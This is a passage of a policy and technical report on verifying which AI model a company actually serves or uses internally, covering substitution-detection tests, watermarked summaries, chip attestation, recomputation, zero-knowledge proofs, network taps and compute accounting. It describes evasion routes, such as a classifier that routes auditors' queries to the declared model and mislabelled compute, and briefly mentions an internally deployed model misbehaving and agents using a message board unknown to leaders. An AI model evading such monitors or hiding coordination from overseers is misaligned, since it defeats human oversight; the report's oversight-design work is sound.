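To set the threshold τ, the auditor simulates many honest audits under each configuration and finds the 95th percentile of *K* for each one. The threshold is the highest of these percentiles, τ = max over *c* in *C* of *q*_0.95(*K* | *c*). So no configuration on the list should cause false alarms in more than about 5% of audits.

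Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B, two open models. They judged these services honest from the providers' documentation and a short technical check, so they could have missed a cheat. With 200 queries, the test flagged no service in more than 6.9% of audits. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and needed a few minutes of computing on one chip. The older Gao, Liang and Guestrin test, calibrated on the same list of configurations, never detected 10% dilution in the main comparison.

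The next table gives API-TAIL's power when the service claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B and sent answers of up to 400 tokens, again with 200 queries.

| Substitute | 5% dilution | 10% dilution | 25% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
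| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The bottom two rows use the same substitute model and differ only in who served it. Doubling the queries to 400 did not help with the version from the developer's platform. An auditor who had tested only the outside provider's version would have been far too confident in the method.

The composite null hypothesis also covers only the configurations on the list. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties and similar settings from the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 27% on short answers. Adding a configuration can prevent such false alarms, but it can also raise τ and cause the test to miss more real substitutions.

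This test would usually miss very slight dilution. In the four main experiments, τ was between 5 and 8, so an alarm required at least six to nine odd answers, depending on the experiment. At ε = 1%, only two of 200 answers would come from B on average. Even if all of B's answers stood out, the count would rarely pass the threshold.

### Long conversations

The real model's answers also depend on earlier turns in the conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies a reseller that uses the real model for the first four turns and a cheaper one after that. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, so later turns cost more, and the switch cuts the bill by 52% to 61%.

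The cheaper model tends to imitate the style of the earlier answers. When Claude Haiku took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier's detection rate was 54%, compared with 87% when Haiku had written the whole conversation. Training the classifier on examples of such switches raised the rate only to 62%.

Tests that prompt a model for random numbers still caught the substitutes, but they also flagged honest models. Gemma 3 27B gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in short conversations, but after a long conversation it gave 7 in 77% of cases. In long sessions, an auditor whose reference answers came only from short conversations would have flagged the honest Gemma every time and an honest Claude Sonnet 28% of the time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test did even worse, flagging each of nine honest models in at least 55% of trials.

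Tian proposes a test called LINEUP that compares a suspect service's replies with the official service's. At each turn of a conversation, the auditor sends the history to the official service four times and ranks all five replies by how typical they are of the claimed model. An honest reply has a one in five chance of ranking last, so a single last place is weak evidence against the service. LINEUP therefore combines the ranks from all the turns into a single test. An honest service has only a 1 in 625 chance of ranking last four times in a row.

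When the claimed model was Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP flagged 81% of substituted sessions and 5.6% of honest ones after four turns. The check took 16 calls to the official service, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. LINEUP was much weaker against dilution, in which the reseller substitutes another model on only some turns. In experiments with open models, when the reseller replaced a random quarter of the later turns, LINEUP detected the substitution only about 35% of the time after eight turns.

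The tester also has to collect the official answers at about the same time as the suspect replies. In one run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. That sample is small, but the false-alarm rate returned to normal when he collected both at the same time.

LINEUP's queries are ordinary conversation turns, so they are hard for the provider to recognise. Questions about random numbers or a model's identity are much easier to spot. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of these and similar test questions and mistook 1% of real users' requests for tests. A dishonest provider could use such a classifier to send the auditor's questions to A and everyone else's to B.

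### Marking the model's summaries

If the company cooperates, an auditor can add a watermark to the claimed model's output, a statistical pattern that only someone with the key can find. Many models that reason at length before answering show the user a short summary of that reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in these summaries.

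For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use these tokens more often in its summaries. To check a summary later, the auditor counts the chosen tokens and compares the total with that model's usual count. If the total is too low, another model probably wrote the summary.

The researchers tested this on four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Half of the summaries came from a substitute. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per summary, the method detected an average of 99.9% of substituted summaries on maths questions, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. The lowest detection rate for any combination of models was 87.4%.

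Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference to detection. A bilingual rewrite, which replaced many of the words, reduced detection on maths to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A provider could also collect marked summaries and train another model to imitate them. In the worst case, the auditor accepted 63% of these forgeries.

The method checks only which model wrote the summary, so a company could have model B answer the question and model A write the summary, and the summary would still pass. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that verifying the answer would require a technical link between the answer and the summary, or evidence from the company's machines, such as hardware attestation. The company also has to install the add-on. A regulator could require this by law, but a suspicious rival or foreign government could not easily arrange it.

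### From resellers to safety audits

A reseller gains by substituting a cheaper model, but the safety concern is that a company may be running a model that is stronger or less restricted than the one tested. A test that looks for any difference between two models should in principle work whichever is stronger. IRIS gives some evidence of this, because Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested pairs of models with each substituted for the other. When Gemma 3 27B answered 30% of the requests to a service that claimed to run the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, 80 queries were enough to detect the substitution every time.

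A frontier company's undisclosed model would be harder to recognise if it were a later checkpoint of the model the company had submitted, because the two would share most of their training and tests do worst on similar models. API-TAIL struggled to tell Qwen3.8-27B from the release before it, and two checkpoints a month apart could be more alike than those two releases. The extra month of training might still have given the later checkpoint a dangerous ability. An auditor looking for that ability would do better to test for it directly than to ask the model for random numbers.

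Ordinary questions won't reveal that a company has removed its misuse filters, so the auditor has to send requests that the filters should block. But the company may remove the filters only for certain customers, and the calculations above hold only if it treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's. If the auditor's account always gets A and a favoured partner always gets B, then ε is zero for the auditor, and no number of queries will reveal B. Auditors can use ordinary-looking accounts and realistic questions to make it harder for the company to single them out, but they cannot query the service as the partner without the partner's help.

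The reference copy is also harder to get. API-TAIL needs A's weights, which anyone can download for Qwen or Gemma but frontier companies keep secret. IRIS and LINEUP need only genuine answers. An auditor checking a reseller can get these from the developer's official service, but an auditor checking the developer can't rely on that service, because it is the one under suspicion.

Evaluators could partly solve this problem by saving a large set of a model's answers during pre-release testing, then sending the same prompts to the public service after release and comparing the answers. A match would be evidence that the public was getting the tested model, as a promise of pre-release testing requires. The company would have to tell the evaluators about updates and changes to settings, or legitimate changes would cause false alarms.

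This check could work under all three kinds of agreement, though more easily under some than others. A regulator could require a company to keep the tested version available for comparison. Rival companies could have a neutral evaluator hold the saved answers, so that no company had to give its weights to a competitor. A foreign government could query a public service without sending inspectors, but it would still need a reference that both sides trusted.

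None of these methods can detect a model that the company doesn't offer publicly. If a company serves model A to its customers, as it claims, while its researchers use model B, the public service will correctly pass every test. An embedded evaluator could also query the company's internal services, but only those the evaluator knew about.

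## Proving which model runs on a declared machine

An evaluator who queries a service, public or internal, has only its answers to go on. With access to the machines behind the service, an auditor can try to connect the file that passed the safety tests with the calculation that produced a particular answer. This takes four steps:

1. The company publishes a hash of model A's weights.
2. The auditor tests a model whose weights have that hash.
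3. The machines log what goes into the model and what comes out.
4. The auditor picks logged jobs at random and re-runs them with the tested weights.

| Step | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the hash | The company had settled on these exact weights by this date | Nobody can make a second file with the same hash |
| Testing | The test results belong to those weights | The auditor, or a machine the auditor trusts, computed the hash of the weights under test |
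| Logging | The company has committed itself to one account of what the machines did | The company cannot edit the log later, and the log is complete |
| Re-running | The sampled answers came from the tested weights, or from something very close to them | The checking machine is honest, and the auditor allows for the right amount of honest variation |

If every assumption holds, the auditor can conclude that these machines ran model A, with a confidence limited by the sample size. The company could still be running model B on a computer outside the scheme.

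### Committing to the weights

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. Once a company has published the code for A's weights, it can't later claim that different weights are the ones it meant. The code also reveals practically nothing about the weights, so a rival or a foreign government could safely hold it.

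Rounding the weights changes the hash, but the auditor can apply the same rounding to the tested weights and check that the hashes match. The company should also commit to the system prompt, the misuse filters and the other software around the model, because a finding that A is safe to use applies only to the whole system.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests a much broader rule. Companies would commit to every checkpoint and the data behind it, and lodge these commitments with at least one independent body. A second rule would require approval before any deployment, including internal deployment. The forty researchers with the untested July checkpoint could not use it until it was on the approved list.

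### Testing without exchanging secrets

The auditor also needs to know that the weights being tested are the ones with the published hash. The auditor could compute the hash directly if the company handed over the weights, but frontier companies guard their weights closely. If the company computes the hash itself, the auditor has to take its word. A sealed computing environment could solve this by letting the company load the weights and the evaluator load the test questions, then releasing only the score and the hash.

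Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this kind on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that it aims to build trust in "proprietary model benchmarks" through cryptographically secure environments. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer does not see the evaluator's questions and the evaluator does not see the developer's weights. Keeping the questions secret protects the test as well as the evaluator, because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer them.

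A pilot with this aim protects the secrets that go into a test and makes the score more believable, but it can succeed without showing that the tested model is the deployed one. To show that, the environment would have to release the hash of the weights it tested, and an auditor would then have to confirm that the machines serving customers or staff run the same weights. Without the auditor's check, a company could take part in a perfectly run double-blind test of model A and give its researchers model B.

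### Attestation

The cheapest way to make the second check is to ask the machine. Some AI chips already on the market support attestation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the chip.
2. As the machine starts, it computes hashes of the software it loads.
3. The auditor sends a new random number, so that the company can't reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes.
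5. The auditor confirms with the manufacturer's public records that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

The approved software has to include a program that hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the signed statement. Otherwise the auditor learns which software is running but not which model.

This method adds little computation, because nobody has to repeat the model's computation, and it exposes few secrets. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and everyone in its supply chain. The auditor also has to assume that the company, which physically holds the chip, has not tampered with it or extracted the key, and that the approved software has no serious bugs.

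An American regulator checking an American company might accept these assumptions, perhaps with occasional physical inspections. Rival companies might too, if they all buy from the same manufacturer and none of them controls it. Hostile states would find them much harder to accept. Cankaya doubts that governments would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign intelligence services, let alone the vendors' own governments. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. Because this adds no parts, it is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

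### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

With recomputation, the auditor runs the logged input through the declared model on another machine and compares the result with the logged output. This doesn't depend on a statement from the company's chip, but the outputs don't always match, even when the company did run the declared model.

Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add huge numbers of values, and the order depends on the type of chip, its software and sometimes how many other requests it is handling.

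The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change a word. Suppose model A must choose between "yes" and "no", and one chip calculates the probability of "yes" as 0.6 while another calculates it as 0.60002. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "yes" if the number is below that probability. A draw of 0.37 gives "yes" on both chips, but a draw of 0.60001 gives "no" on the first and "yes" on the second. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the two answers may have little in common.

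The auditor can avoid this by checking each token separately. The company logs the starting value for its random numbers, called the seed. The auditor feeds the logged answer into the declared model and checks, at each position, whether the model would have produced the logged token with the random number the seed gives for that position. An accidental switch from "yes" to "no" then counts as a single mismatch, because the check continues from the logged token. This is also faster than generating the answer again, since a chip can process all the tokens of a finished answer together.

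DiFR, a method published in 2025, compares tokens in this way. In its developers' tests, it almost perfectly detected a copy rounded to 4-bit numbers from about 300 tokens of output. Cai and colleagues could hardly detect quantised copies from a service's text, so access to the seed and a trusted copy of the weights makes a large difference. A variant of DiFR that also records compressed traces of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens.

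TOPLOC, from the same year, also relies on internal calculations. The provider stores a short code for them, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so codes for a trillion tokens would take up about 8 terabytes, a trivial amount for a large data centre. The auditor re-runs the calculations and compares the results with the code, allowing for small numerical differences. In its developers' experiments, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when the two sides used different types of chip. But both methods were tested on open models far smaller than frontier models, and success in an experiment is weaker evidence than success against a company trying to evade detection.

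### Setting the tolerance

To decide how many mismatches to accept, the auditor first runs the declared model on a range of trusted machines and counts how often their outputs differ. Suppose they differ on 1% of tokens. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, an honest company would average 100 mismatches. If mismatches are independent and the auditor raises an alarm above 130, an honest company will trigger it less than 0.2% of the time.

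If a company produced another 1% of its tokens in some undeclared way and none of them matched, the auditor would find about 199 mismatches on average and would almost certainly notice. If the undeclared share were 0.1%, the average would be about 110, and the alarm would go off only about 3% of the time.

With a larger sample of a million tokens, the same 0.1% would stand out clearly if the auditor knew that the honest rate was exactly 1%. But if ordinary changes in software and chips can move the honest rate anywhere between 0.9% and 1.1%, the auditor has to tolerate 1.1%, and no sample is large enough to reveal a company whose total rate stays below that. So an agreement could gain more from requiring standard software that always adds numbers in the same order than from adding more checks. Some researchers have achieved identical results on different Nvidia chips this way.

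*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal analysis whose author spent about a week on the question, estimates that about 1% of output in current prototypes is unexplained. That share is easily low enough to catch a company that serves the wrong model to most of its staff, but it may be too high for an agreement that has to rule out even a small amount of hidden work.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

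Re-running a job requires a machine that holds the weights and the user's data, and somebody has to trust that machine. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for it. The company proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. If *C* is the published hash, *x* the input and *y* the output, the statement is:

There are weights *W* such that hash(*W*) = *C*, and running *W* on *x* gives *y*.

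The auditor can check the proof on an ordinary computer and never sees *W*. The company can't produce a valid proof for an answer from model B, even if it has tampered with its chips, because B's weights have a different hash.

Earlier systems took hundreds of seconds to produce such a proof for a single query to a model with billions of parameters, and frontier models are thought to be far larger. Suppose a proof takes 300 seconds on one machine and a service answers ten million queries a day. Proving every answer would keep about 35,000 machines running around the clock, while proving a random 3,000 answers a day would need about 11. Sampling could therefore make even slow proofs practical, as long as the company committed to all its answers before learning which ones it had to prove.

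Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a proof system the company developed with researchers from EPFL and MIT, among others. A provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that customers could use this to catch a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user. It also thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. Anthropic would be among the companies under inspection, so rivals and regulators would want to examine the system before relying on it.

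Researchers are also working on a method that takes much less computing than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee. The company commits to the intermediate results of a calculation, and the auditor asks to see a few of them, chosen at random.

Even a perfect proof covers only the input and output specified in it. It does not show that the answer reached the person who asked or, more seriously for an auditor worried about model B, that the machine did nothing else that day.

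### Recording the network traffic

Cankaya tries to close this gap by recording the traffic in and out of the machines independently of the company's own log. He designed the system for two hostile states. The inspected side may be a government working together with all its companies, and the inspecting side may be trying to steal their secrets. A single request would go through the system as follows:

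1. A passive splitter copies the light in the fibre-optic cable that connects a group of servers to the outside. A simple device called a network tap receives the copy. It cannot be reprogrammed and does not interpret the traffic.
2. The tap hashes everything that passes and sends the hashes to both sides. The traffic itself stays with the company, which has to store it or be able to reproduce it.
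3. The company writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which requests.
4. Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The company has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed auditing environment inside its own building.
5. Each side has its own computer in that environment. Both computers reassemble the request, check it against the hashes and re-run it with the declared model. They also check whether the model is on the approved list and whether the use is a permitted one.
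6. The two computers compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the building only if they agree, and normally contains nothing except the hashes that passed.

The company has to commit to its log before it knows what the verifier will pick, so it can't alter it afterwards. Leaving a job out doesn't work either if its traffic crossed the tap, because the verifier may pick that traffic and the company will have to explain it.

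If the company can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the company may have run something else or misdescribed the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the two computers disagree, nothing leaves the building and the two sides also investigate. Cankaya leaves the form of these investigations, one of the hardest parts, to the negotiators.

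The company also needs protection from the verifier's equipment, so it receives a copy of everything the tap sends and can recompute the hashes to check that they contain nothing else. The company's own device then passes the signal on, removing any message hidden in the timing or the light, and the verifier gets a copy back to check that the company has not altered it. Only the simplest parts, such as the glass splitters, have to satisfy both sides, and inspectors can examine those under a microscope. A device could still be rigged to leak one bit of information by failing, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

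Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion and ideally less than $100 million. He also wants it to be installable within weeks or months, using existing parts. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these targets. The system also depends on continuous physical security, with cameras, sensors or vetted guards watching who touches the equipment.

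The draft leaves two technical questions open. Much of a server's traffic, such as engineers logging in or loading files, has nothing to do with a model's answers, and Cankaya asks other experts how much of it a company could realistically explain. The taps also cover only the link to the outside. The connections among the chips carry far more data, so tapping them would cost more and could slow the machines down. Work that stayed entirely within a group of servers would be harder to see, so he suggests occasional checks of the servers' memory as a second source of evidence.

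### How the methods compare

| Method | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 | Secrets at risk | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Low | Available on some current chips | Few | The chip's maker and its suppliers |
| Recomputation | Grows with the share of work re-run, plus storage for logs | Pilot systems | Weights and user data, if the checking machine leaks | Whoever controls the checking machine, and whoever keeps the log |
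| Zero-knowledge proofs | High for each answer, though sampling reduces the total | Research | Almost none | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Network recording | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware | Pilot systems | Few, if only hashes leave the building | The people who install and guard the taps |

The methods work best in combination. Network recording supplies a log that the company can't secretly edit, and recomputation or a proof then shows which model produced the entries. A domestic regulator might need only attestation with some recomputation by a licensed auditor, which would be much simpler than having two sets of computers check each other. Companies could use the same arrangement for agreements between themselves, with a neutral auditor.

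All of them also leave records that someone could analyse later. Cankaya sees this as an advantage, because a verifier can re-examine old records with better software and a company can't know what that software will catch. But the same records would let an adversary draw the inferences that worry Daley. He argues that the inspected side should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, but he considers it unproven that this can be done for a frontier data centre against a hostile state. Cankaya's design partly meets this demand, because the inspected side keeps the traffic and sees everything that leaves.

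*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes early engineering work at two firms. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so its results should be more informative than a developer's tests of its own method.

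David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, judged in December that the tools were not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but the firms' own descriptions of pilots and testbeds are consistent with his view. He thinks that if states agreed to pause training immediately, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. The verification tools would then allow them to reopen the data centres.

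### Should an agreement allow only inference from approved models?

The simplest rule to verify with these tools may be that declared machines can run approved models and do nothing else. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored computers perform only inference, and only from permitted models. The main alternative, training verification, checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations.

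Inference is easier to check than training, which continually changes the weights. During inference the approved weights stay fixed, so the auditor can compare every sampled answer with the same file. Inference also needs much less communication. Servers answering questions mostly exchange text with the outside, while servers training a model together usually have to exchange huge sets of numbers. Limits on communication could therefore hinder training without disrupting ordinary use.

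Amodo's and Lucid's work fits this approach, although they don't present it as the only option. They list claims that a company might prove, first that computers are doing only inference, and then that a particular model that has passed certain tests is doing the company's internal AI research. The second claim is very close to the problem of model B. The list also includes training that follows agreed code and data, and the firms want governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Lui reports that the verification plan in *AI 2040* recommends starting with inference only and adding verified training later.

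Another proposal would use the chips themselves to enforce the rule. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and instead make chips that can only run existing models. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could accept only approved models. This would prevent violations on the new chips, whereas recomputation would only detect them. But the training-capable chips already in data centres would still need a separate solution.

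Lui warns against committing all or most technical and political effort to inference-only verification. She does not call it useless or want researchers to stop working on it, and she accepts that it could support a coordinated global pause on training. She is also not arguing for a rush into training verification, which she considers arguably harder. So the dispute is mostly about how much money and political effort to commit to one approach before anyone knows what an agreement will say.

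One reason for caution is that the line between inference and training is less clear than it looks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and then learns from the results, and the attempts are inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that limits on communication might therefore do little to slow this kind of training, particularly if a company or state had some undeclared computers as well. Its author wanted at least one of three stricter measures:

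- The auditor can account for more than 95% of the computation or memory on the monitored servers.
- The servers' memory is erased every few minutes.
- Recomputation leaves less than 0.01% of the output unexplained, about a hundredth of what current prototypes leave.

A verifier could check a server's memory by filling the space that the approved model doesn't need with random-looking data, then asking for pieces of it at short notice. A server that had used the space for something else could not answer in time. The check would have to be very precise, though. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-gigabyte model would take up only 0.005% of it.

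The author at first knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards, but after more thought and conversations added that developing them at short notice seemed feasible, and that memory checks and recomputation would probably work. This partly answers the technical objection, but it is a forecast. The author also thinks that any of the stricter measures, if introduced early enough, would probably gain at least a year, because developers would first have to find ways of training around it. That estimate assumes AI is not greatly speeding up developers' research.

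The political objection seems stronger. Amodei's version of pacing does not halt training, so a system that can verify only inference would be checking a stricter agreement than he proposes. A complete ban on training would also stop some safety work. When OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in internal use, the company retrained it to follow its instructions better. Under an inference-only rule, OpenAI could only have restricted or withdrawn the model. Supporters can answer that a pause is meant for emergencies, and that *AI 2040* would add verified training later.

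The dispute matters less for the narrower question of which model a company's staff are using. An auditor who can match sampled answers to an approved list can find model B running on a declared machine, even if the company is also allowed to train models elsewhere. The auditor would only need to know which machines are for training and which are for use.

A rule about what a model is used for is harder to verify. Anthropic's 14-day promise, for example, exempts safety work. A re-run would show that the new model wrote a piece of code, but not whether the code was for safety work. A person or an AI would have to read the work to determine that. Cankaya treats the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch, and suggests that AI inspectors could read the sampled jobs inside the sealed environment. The inspectors would have to judge whether an experiment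 on making training more stable, for example, counts as safety research or capability research, and the company's own researchers might disagree about that.

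## Accounting for all of a company's declared computing power

An auditor who can match sampled answers to an approved model may still not know what the company's other machines were doing. A compute account covers all of them. Every model, disclosed or not, has to run on some chip for some time. If an auditor knows how many chips a company has and can explain what they were all doing, the company has little computing power left to run an undeclared model.

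The unit is the GPU-hour, meaning one AI chip available for one hour. A company with a million chips has 336 million GPU-hours every two weeks, and the auditor calculates

unexplained hours = hours available − hours of logged work − idle hours

A remainder near zero is reassuring only if the log and the idle figure are accurate. The calculation covers only the chips the company declared, so finding undeclared chips requires other methods.

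Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue that computing power suits this kind of oversight because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims about the size and speed of a developer's computing resources among those that verification could cover. Establishing the starting total takes some work, however, because the computing power a developer uses can differ from what it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates use by five leading developers, some of which mostly rent from cloud companies. Renting may help the auditor, since the cloud company has its own record of what it supplied.

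### From log to published disclosure

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published two posts proposing Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that nearly every way of pacing AI would need these disclosures. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explained how the disclosures would work, in four steps.

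The company first logs every job. Each entry lists the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, and the other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | Does the entry name a model? | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | The job's owner | No | Code and datasets; links to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started |
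| Serving customers | The customer's account | Yes | Amount of text; usually a transcript; whether the work feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The account that made the request | Yes | The same, plus links to any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Yes | Amount of text; usually a transcript; a link to the work under monitoring |

The model field is the most useful for finding model B. An auditor can compare the models named in the log with the models that evaluators have tested. Dean and Larsen's sample database has entries for the models "m5", "m5-mini" and "m6-preview". If evaluators had tested only the first two, the auditor would ask about the third. The owner and account fields would show whom to ask.

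The company could also run B and log it as m5. The logged name doesn't prove which weights ran, so the auditor would have to re-run some of the logged work. R&D entries don't name a model, but if an AI agent started an experiment, the auditor can follow the entry's links to the agent and then to the model behind it.

In the second step, the company converts its chips to a common unit, sorts the work and estimates how much of its capacity was idle. The unit is usually the H100-equivalent, based on an Nvidia chip. If the company understated the power of half its capacity by 10% in this conversion, its total would be about 5% too low.

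Dean and Larsen use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. They count work as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Idle capacity includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

They give one example of the result for a company that isn't pacing and another for a company that has moved computing power away from capabilities research.

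| Use | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. These made-up examples have no separate line for internal inference, so the public couldn't tell from them how much computing power went to models that staff were using.

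The third step is to publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The company would also explain its method, estimate its error rate, list the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects. It would choose these projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used.

If 10% of the computing power labelled non-capabilities really went to capabilities work, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 projects described was mislabelled, according to the formula for sampling a log. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from a description the company wrote.

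A third-party auditor then verifies the disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls its principles for such audits a long-term and deliberately ambitious vision, so companies may have trouble finding auditors who are ready to do this.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Because that law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, they want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then investigate their own companies more thoroughly to avoid signing something false. Such an investigation could have helped at OpenAI, where one team knew about the agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incidents did.

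### Why the basic version is too weak

Dean and Larsen judge their baseline method "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown", because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. The company writes the log, sorts the work and estimates the idle time, so an auditor who checks these records only against each other could approve a set that is consistent but false.

Dean and Larsen worry that executives might lie or that employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They also worry that people might drift into gaming the measure without telling an outright lie, for example by using computers that the account leaves out or by labeling capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly in each report that they have done neither.

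The figure for idle chips also needs checking. It is 7% in both examples, which would be 70,000 chips at a company with a million. An idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one, so an independent power reading could show whether the chips were idle.

The electric current a busy chip draws might also help show what the chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a small test in which a monitor outside the chip measures this current and compares its pattern with a reference recording of the declared work. If the recording is corrupt, the check can fail without anyone noticing. A rival or foreign government would therefore want to know who made the recordings, as well as who installed the monitors.

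Dean and Larsen argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to defeat them. This figure is a projection, not the result of a trial at a company. In the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, they write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

The headline claim leaves open what the 6% is a percentage of, and this matters a great deal. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's computing power. If the error is 6% of all the company's computing power, the true share could be as high as 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If the error is 6% of the capabilities share itself, the true share could be at most 15.9%. Negotiators would have to settle which is meant before deciding whether the system was good enough.

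### What fits inside 6%

Suppose a company has computing power equivalent to one million H100s, and the error is 6% of that total. This interpretation of the error gives a dishonest company the most room to hide computing power. One million H100s is a plausible size for a frontier company. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses Anthropic's computing power as a rough comparison for 1.2 million H100s.

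Six per cent of a million is 60,000 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of this maximum, two weeks (about 1.21 million seconds) gives

60,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.21 × 10^6 ≈ 2.9 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A company could therefore hide a training run of that size within the error of a single two-week report. In about seven weeks, the same chips would pass 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under the three American state laws.

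This is close to a worst case. The company would have to use the whole margin, with every error in its favour, and the chips would have to be connected well enough to train one model. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of 2026, although better algorithms would now produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. An auditor who saw the same discrepancy in several consecutive reports would have good reason to investigate, but there might be no discrepancy if the company had mislabelled the work.

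Running a finished model takes far less. Suppose forty researchers each keep ten AI agents working around the clock, and each agent writes 50 tokens per second. Suppose also that model B uses 200 billion parameters for each token. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter per token, so the researchers need

40 × 10 × 50 × 2 × 200 billion = 8 × 10^15 operations per second

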